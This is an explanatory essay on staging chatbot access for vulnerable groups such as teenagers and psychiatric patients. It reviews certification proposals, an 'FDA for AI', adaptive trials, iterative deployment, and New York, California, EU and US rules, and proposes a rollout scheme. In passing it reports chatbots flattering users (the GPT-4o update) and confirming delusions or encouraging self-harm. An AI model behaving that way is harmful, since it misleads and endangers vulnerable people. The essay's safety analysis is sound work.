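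Koh also reports that Zhang Renwen, a communication researcher in Singapore, proposes making the safety filters for young people the default for everyone. This would protect teenagers who lie about their age and adults in a crisis, since companies can't reliably identify either group. Adults would have to accept more refusals or switch the filters off. If switching them off took one click, teenagers would do it too.

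### Delaying access without stopping research

A company can study a vulnerable group early without giving the whole group early access. Much of the evidence against admitting vulnerable people last supports only including them in research.

| Does the company study the group early? | When does the whole group get access? | Example | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | With everyone else | ChatGPT in 2022 | Many people exposed, with little evidence about them |
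| No | Later | Many new medicines for children | Unapproved use meanwhile, and evidence that arrives years late |
| Yes | With everyone else | A medicine tested in adolescents alongside adults | Some evidence before wide use |
| Yes | Later | A chatbot tested with supervised teenage volunteers before other teenagers get it | Few people exposed until the results are in |

The pregnancy case counts against the first two rows but not the last, because a company could have studied pregnant women early while health authorities still waited for the results before recommending the vaccine to all of them. That wait would have done harm too, since the virus was killing people in the meantime. The harm from a delay depends on what people have without the product. A pregnant woman in a pandemic had no good substitute for a vaccine, while a teenager waiting for the next version of ChatGPT still has the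 current one.

Early studies can be fairly small. A supervised three-month study of 300 teenagers could catch common problems, such as lost sleep, without exposing millions of people, though it couldn't rule out rare harms.

The greater danger is that a temporary delay becomes permanent. A company that has closed its product to teenagers has little commercial reason to pay for a study of them, and it may fear being sued if a volunteer is harmed. To keep the delay temporary, the company could commit at the start to completing a particular study by a deadline and publishing the results even if they are bad. Drug companies have missed many such deadlines, so someone outside the company would need the power to penalise it for missing this one.

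## Proposals and laws for staged access to AI

A chatbot that is safe for most people may be dangerous for psychiatric patients, who may understand the same words differently. *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (Garcia, Chua and Brah, 2025) proposes Dynamic Contextual Certification to address this. The proposal is probably the closest anyone has come to a detailed plan for staging access by vulnerability.

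### When an ordinary answer is the wrong one

A language model tends to give the answers that its training makes most probable, and these suit the people whose writing it learned from. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that a drug cartel is after them and asks what to do. Advice to call the police or go into hiding would be sensible for most people who wrote that, but it would confirm the delusion of someone with paranoid schizophrenia. A paranoid patient might also misread a harmless phrase. Most people would take "Do everyone a favour, please" as a request for help, but the patient might take it as an order to kill themselves.

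More accurate models wouldn't solve this. A chatbot usually can't determine from a message whether the cartel is real. Even if it correctly identified the belief as false, it would still need an appropriate response. A psychiatrist might acknowledge the patient's fear, gently test the belief, or change the subject, depending on how ill the patient is and how much they trust the psychiatrist. Contradicting someone in acute distress can make them more agitated.

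Developers could train a model on conversations with psychiatric patients, but Garcia and colleagues think this would only help with common patterns. They cite a count of 227 symptom combinations that qualify as major depression. They also imagine an anxious patient running out of medication during a snowstorm while the partner who usually calms them is stranded at work. A chatbot trained on anxious patients might suggest calling the partner, which could make the patient feel more alone. Tracking the patient's location, phone use and heart rate would supply some of the missing context, but it would greatly reduce the patient's privacy and might frighten a paranoid patient further.

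The argument is mostly conceptual, and many of the examples are invented. Garcia and colleagues also cite two reported suicides of chatbot users, including Sewell Setzer's, but two cases don't show how common the problem is. How often models give the "typical" answer to a delusional user depends on how companies train them, and OpenAI has trained ChatGPT specifically to handle delusions better. Still, the audit with simulated patients found the most concerning behaviour with psychosis and mania, roughly as the argument predicts. Human helpers also lack context, especially on a crisis line. Garcia and colleagues accept that the patient in the snowstorm couldn't have seen a therapist either, and they don't want to ban chatbots from psychiatry.

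### Certifying a use and a context together

Dynamic Contextual Certification has four phases:

- In Phase 1, clinicians closely supervise the chatbot in a low-risk setting, such as exercises in cognitive behavioural therapy for people with mild depression or anxiety. They log the conversations and look for the point at which it starts to fail.
- In Phase 2, they extend it to similar patients, for example from people with chronic depression to people who have both depression and anxiety. Trained overseers watch for problems, and nobody assumes that the earlier results carry over.
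- In Phase 3, it becomes available for general clinical use or directly to the public, but only for the uses and groups that passed the earlier phases.
- In Phase 4, monitoring continues indefinitely, and a substantial model update or a new use triggers a new evaluation.

Each certificate covers a specific use in a specific context. A chatbot might have permission to guide mildly depressed adults through exercises under a clinician's supervision, but not to do the same with teenagers. Extending its use to adolescents with mood disorders would require a separate exploratory phase. If harm appears in one group, the certifying body can withdraw permission for that group and leave the other permissions in place, much as a medicine can lose one of its approved uses.

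This order starts with mildly ill people, rather than moving from experts to the public to vulnerable users. Researchers therefore learn about patients before the public gets the product, which avoids many of the drawbacks of leaving vulnerable groups out of research.

Garcia and colleagues don't specify sample sizes, thresholds, who would issue the certificates, or how to evaluate and repair a model after a failure. The number of certificates could also quickly become unmanageable. Five uses, six groups of patients and a choice of text or voice make 60 combinations. With 300 people for each, a company would need 18,000 participants to certify one version of its model.

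They do answer the worry that so much caution would delay help for the sake of a small group. About 23% of Americans had some form of mental illness in 2022, and although most of them wouldn't interpret answers atypically, a rare harm can justify strong precautions if it is severe enough. But delaying help can also cause severe harm, since untreated depression can kill people. A bigger problem is that many people in distress already talk to general chatbots at home, and a certificate for psychiatric use wouldn't affect those conversations.

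### Whether an "FDA for AI" could work

A certificate matters only if someone can refuse to issue it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether a government agency could have this power over frontier models. It defines approval regulation as a regulator requiring a company to test a product, then using the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The power to refuse gives the company a reason to test properly. A company with other products in development also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, which makes it more likely to keep promises that fall due after approval.

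The table shows the main conditions that, in their account, make this workable for drugs.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The regulator can define the product | A molecule stays the same | Developers and customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools |
| The regulator knows whom to regulate | One company sponsors each application | The company that builds a model may not be the one that offers it to the public |
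| Experts can measure the risks | They know the usual harms, such as liver damage, and can estimate how likely these are | Some of the feared harms have never happened |
| The regulator can observe testing | Companies register trials, and hospitals take part in them | Companies can test in private and share little |
| The regulator can stop unapproved products | Doctors and insurers mostly avoid them | Small or foreign developers may release models without permission |

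Carpenter and Ezell see two main obstacles. A regulator might not be able to enforce its rules and, perhaps more importantly, AI lacks the large samples and well-defined risks that drug approval depends on. They were mostly thinking about catastrophes, and nobody can run a drug-style trial for an engineered pandemic. Harm to vulnerable users fits the drug model much better, because a regulator could list events such as suicide attempts and hospital admissions, and compare thousands of people who use a new model with thousands who don't.

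The other obstacles remain even for this kind of harm. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, which suggests how many people close supervision can require. OpenAI now lets outside assessors examine some of its models, so its testing is easier to observe than it was in 2024, but the company can choose to end the arrangement.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval. The US government could remove dangerous medicines from the market from 1906, but it didn't review drugs before sale until the 1930s or require proof that they worked until 1962. Weaker AI rules, such as a duty to report incidents, could similarly help regulators develop the methods that approval needs. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning this way is dangerous because the first serious failure could be hard to recover from.

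### Trials in which the model may change

A medical trial normally tests one fixed product. In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (2025), Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu argue that this is a poor fit for modern medical AI. Developers usually train a model, freeze it, test it and then deploy it. With "dynamic deployment", the trial takes place during use, and the model can learn from new data and users' feedback while researchers keep measuring what happens to patients. They test the whole system, including the interface and the way doctors use it. The idea builds on adaptive drug trials, in which researchers can drop a dose or move patients to a better treatment under rules set in advance.

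This would help because, strictly speaking, every change to a chatbot restarts the safety count. Researchers would ask whether the developer's way of making changes keeps the system safe, rather than whether one version is safe. But pooling results across versions can hide a bad one. Suppose 2% of patients have a serious setback in a normal month, and one of six monthly versions doubles this to 4%. The average over the six months rises only to 2.3%, which is easy to miss. Researchers would have to report each version separately and keep a comparison group throughout.

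The FDA already allows a cautious form of this for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. Once the agency authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though other changes may need one.

Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that an app can change even when its code stays the same, because an outside supplier may update the underlying model or someone may edit the documents it draws on. A clinic that bought a tested chatbot in March could therefore be using an untested version by May. Running a fixed set of questions after each change would reveal many of the differences in its behavior.

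### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, told developers in 2023 that "gradual iterative deployment is the best way to address the safety issues" with AI, according to The Hill's *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*. He also wanted people to use AI agents early, to get a sense of what the world will be like as agents become more capable. This second reason, giving society time to adapt, would apply even to a model with no faults.

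OpenAI had argued earlier that year in *Our approach to AI safety* that laboratory tests can't predict every way people will use or abuse a system, so "learning from real-world use is a critical component" of making systems safer. It also described releasing new systems to a gradually growing group of people, which sounds similar to staged access. The main difference is that iterative deployment doesn't specify what evidence is needed before the group grows, and it relies on correcting faults after people have encountered them.

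There is good evidence that public use reveals faults that smaller tests miss, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update. Observing conversations also helped OpenAI improve ChatGPT's answers to people in crisis.

In an article in The Hill, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi objects that this uses people as test subjects without their consent. He compares it to a drug company selling a medicine with known safety problems and promising to improve it as people take it. He wants technology companies to test their products on informed volunteers in controlled conditions first, until they can show that the products are safe and effective.

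The comparison is partly unfair, because OpenAI could replace the GPT-4o update in about a day, but nobody can take back a swallowed pill. Correcting faults found in use also does make a product safer, although Mizrahi calls the phrase empty as a safety measure. But he is right about consent, particularly for children. Correction also comes too late for the first people harmed, and it works only for harms the company can see.

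A company can also combine the two approaches by giving a new model to a random 1% of adults first. It then learns from real use and can still stop the rollout before everyone has the model. The practical disagreement is over whether the company should commit beforehand to the conditions for stopping.

### Rules that work as gates

Several laws and bills now restrict which chatbots people can use, but few base the decision to lift those restrictions on evidence. The table shows the status of each law and bill in early December 2026.

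| Rule | Who is covered | What it requires | Status | Can evidence open the gate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York S. 9051-B | Under-18s using almost any general chatbot | None of 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature | Signed, in force from 1 January 2027 | No |
| California SB 243 | Users of companion chatbots, with extra duties towards known minors | A protocol for suicidal users, and reminders and limits for minors | In force since January 2026 | There is no gate |
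| California SB 1119 | Minors using companion chatbots | A risk assessment before release, and independent audits | Signed, with assessments required from 1 July 2027 | It requires evidence but seems to set no pass mark |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | People who are vulnerable because of age, disability, or their social or economic situation | No harmful exploitation of that vulnerability | In force since February 2025 | Only as a defence |
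| MONITOR Act (US bill) | Anyone who would use an advanced model | Government approval before release | Not law | Yes, if it passes |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). It covers any generative AI system that converses with people in an ongoing, adaptive way, not just companion apps, with narrow exceptions such as customer service bots that can't discuss anything else. The forbidden features include claiming human emotions, flattering the user, encouraging secrecy, and asking about feelings beyond what the user's message calls for (New York State Senate, 2026, *S. 9051--B*).

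A company can offer these features only to people whose age it has checked. It can accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. In effect, New York makes the children's version the default. That protects a 14-year-old who would have entered a false birthdate, but adults must prove their age to get the full version. The company must offer more than one way to prove age, including one that needs no government identity document or keeps the user anonymous to the company. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

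One of the 12 bans could make chatbots less safe. It forbids using what a minor disclosed about their health or wellbeing more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session. The aim is presumably to prevent attachment and manipulation. But if a girl mentions her anorexia on Monday and asks for a diet on Tuesday, a chatbot that can't use the first conversation would be more likely to give her one. The ban on unprompted emotional questions could also make a chatbot less likely to check whether a suicidal teenager is safe. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a RAND study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

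The New York restrictions for users under 18 have no exception for features shown to be beneficial. If a careful trial found that lonely teenagers saw more of their friends when a chatbot asked how they were feeling, offering them that feature would still be illegal. The attorney general can add features to the restricted list by regulation, but the law sets out no procedure for removing one. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, which could complicate enforcement. The Business Council, an employers' group, argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the bill would effectively keep minors from educational and general-purpose tools. That seems exaggerated for the signed law, since a company can still serve teenagers if it removes the restricted features,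 though removing all flattery and opinion from a chatbot may be very hard.

New York's legislature also passed a five-year moratorium on toys that contain AI while a task force studies how they affect children, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*. This connects the delay to research, but because the period is fixed, the task force's findings would affect when children get access only if lawmakers act on them.

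An earlier New York law gives adults in crisis some protection. It requires companies that offer AI companions to look for signs of suicidal thoughts, according to the public radio station WSHU (2025). This kind of rule suits people whose vulnerability comes and goes.

### California's assessments and audits

*Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), which became law in October 2025, requires companies to have a protocol for chatbot users who express suicidal thoughts. For minors, companies must also provide break reminders, disclose that the chatbot is AI, and prevent sexually explicit material (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). From July 2027, they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000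 per violation, whichever is greater (California Legislature, *SB 1119* analysis). The law doesn't delay anyone's access, but the reports could provide some of the evidence needed to stage access later.

SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, replaces the duties towards users known to be minors with stricter ones. It comes closer to a gate on release. According to the official summary reproduced by CalMatters (2026), a company must assess the risks to minors before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment must include the results of any evaluation of each harm the law covers. An independent auditor then checks whether the company complies, and the lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law also sets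 time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law.

The summary mentions no result that would block a release. A company that found a serious risk would have to document it, and might face lawsuits if it went ahead and a child was harmed. The threat of lawsuits is a weaker deterrent than a regulator's refusal. Outsiders also won't see much of the evidence. Earlier versions would have sent every audit report to the attorney general, who would have published an annual report on them. Under the final version, the attorney general can ask for a report for cause, and it stays confidential.

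The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have been stricter, barring companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or have sexually explicit interactions with them. In theory, a company could still have offered children a chatbot if it showed that the chatbot wasn't capable of these things, but that may be impossible to show for a system that answers differently each time. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought it might amount to a total ban for minors.

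### The EU's ban and the US bills

Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies when the system's purpose or effect is to distort behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the ban doesn't require a company to prove anything before release. A depressed adult with a job and a good income may not be covered unless the depression counts as a disability.

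The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that grade students or screen job applicants, are closer to drug regulation. Companies must consider whether such a system could harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. They can test it on real people before it goes on sale, normally for up to six months. The authorities must approve the test plan, participants must give informed consent, and the company must protect those who are vulnerable because of age or disability. A company could use a similar procedure for a trial with teenagers, but an ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk under the Act just because teenagers use it. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk rules, which were originally due to apply from August 2026.

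Some members of the US Congress want AI models to need approval before release. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The other two are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A single approval for a whole model would not distinguish between groups of users, as a drug approval can between patients of different ages.

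### A scheme for one new model

A fuller gate might work as follows. Suppose a company already serves hundreds of millions of people, including teenagers, and wants to replace its current model with a new one. People waiting for the new model keep the old one. The numbers here are examples, and a regulator could reasonably choose others.

| Who gets the new model | Evidence needed first | Sample and length | Reason to pause |
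| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security experts and clinicians | Misuse tests passed, and answers to crisis prompts no worse than the old model's | 500 people, 2 weeks | A serious jailbreak or a new kind of dangerous answer |
| Randomly chosen adults | Faults from the expert stage fixed and retested | 1.1 million, and as many on the old model, 4 weeks | A clear rise in replies that encourage dependence, delusions or self-harm |
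| Supervised volunteers: adult psychiatric patients, and 16- and 17-year-olds | The same as for the random adults | 300 in each group, and as many on the old model, 12 weeks | Two serious harms linked to the new model in either group |
| All adults | No clear rise among the random adults | Everyone aged 18 and over | The same as for the random adults |
| All 16- and 17-year-olds | A good result from the volunteers of that age | A random tenth for 4 weeks, then the rest | A clear rise compared with those still waiting |
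| Ages 13 to 15 | A supervised study of their own, after the older teenagers' study | The same as for older teenagers | The same as for older teenagers |

The company can't know in advance which adults will have a crisis, so it also needs a rule for individual conversations. When a conversation outside the supervised studies shows signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, the old model answers. The new model handles these conversations only after the patient study has gone well and clinicians who don't know which model wrote each reply have judged its replies at least as good as the old model's. Anthropic already does something similar when it sends risky hacking questions to an older model.

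An independent board reviews the supervised studies and decides whether the chatbot plausibly contributed to each serious harm, such as a suicide attempt. The two-harm rule would stop a study of 300 people about 80% of the time if the true rate of such harm were 1 in 100, and about 4% of the time if it were 1 in 1,000. With 300 people on each model, researchers could also detect fairly small differences (about 0.23 standard deviations) in common outcomes such as sleep or loneliness.

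To make rollback possible, the company keeps the old model running for six months after the last group has switched, and it rehearses switching back before the large adult test. Someone outside the product team can order a rollback for a single group or use, so adults wouldn't have to lose their coding assistant because of a problem with teenagers' late-night conversations.

Updates go into three classes, which the company defines before launch:

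- Repairs that don't affect what the model writes go ahead after an automatic check.
- Changes to the model's training or standing instructions require new tests with crisis prompts and replayed conversations. The company compares the results with the last version that went through every stage, so that a series of small changes can't add up unnoticed.
- A new model, or a feature such as a voice or a long-term memory, goes back to the beginning.

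The GPT-4o update would have belonged in the second class.

### Where the scheme would break down

The scheme covers one company's app, but the same model might also power a companion app, a school tutor and a toy made by other companies. The companion app could give the model to 13-year-olds on the first day. The developer could require its customers to open access in the same order, and the law could hold whoever runs the app responsible, as New York's does. But small companies could rarely afford a trial with 300 teenagers. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that companies that deploy other people's models often lack the expertise and information to test them well. These companies could rely on the developer's results only if they used the model in a similar way. If a company instructed the model to act jealous when the user mentions friends, for example, those results would be nearly useless.

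Frequent releases are harder to handle. Adults would get the new model after about six weeks. With two weeks to analyse each study, all 16- and 17-year-olds would have it after about five months, and younger teenagers after about eight. At the pace of Anthropic's Fable releases in 2026, younger teenagers would be about three generations behind. If newer models handle crises better, the delay could hurt these teenagers. The company could run the full teenage study only for large changes and otherwise rely on the previous model's results, if both models behaved alike on tests with teenage prompts. It could also let the younger group skip a generation. Either choice would make the scheme workable but weaken its evidence.

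Some users would end up in the wrong group. If age prediction still misses about 12% of minors, those teenagers would get the new model along with the adults. The rule for crisis conversations would protect some of them by keeping detected conversations on the old model. If the new model gives twice as many dangerous replies to people in crisis, and the company detects 80% of their conversations, dangerous replies would rise by 20% instead of 100%. The rule works only if the detector doesn't depend on the user's stated age, and it doesn't protect someone who never mentions being in trouble. The company would also hold back some adults by mistake, but they would keep the old model while they appealed.

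Staged access is hardest to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer could complete every stage on its own servers before publishing the model, but after publication it couldn't pause access, roll back a version or redirect a conversation. Other people could remove the safeguards within hours. Most 14-year-olds use ready-made apps, so a law that binds the companies behind those apps would still protect many of them. It would do little to protect teenagers who use a free app run anonymously from abroad or run the model on a laptop.
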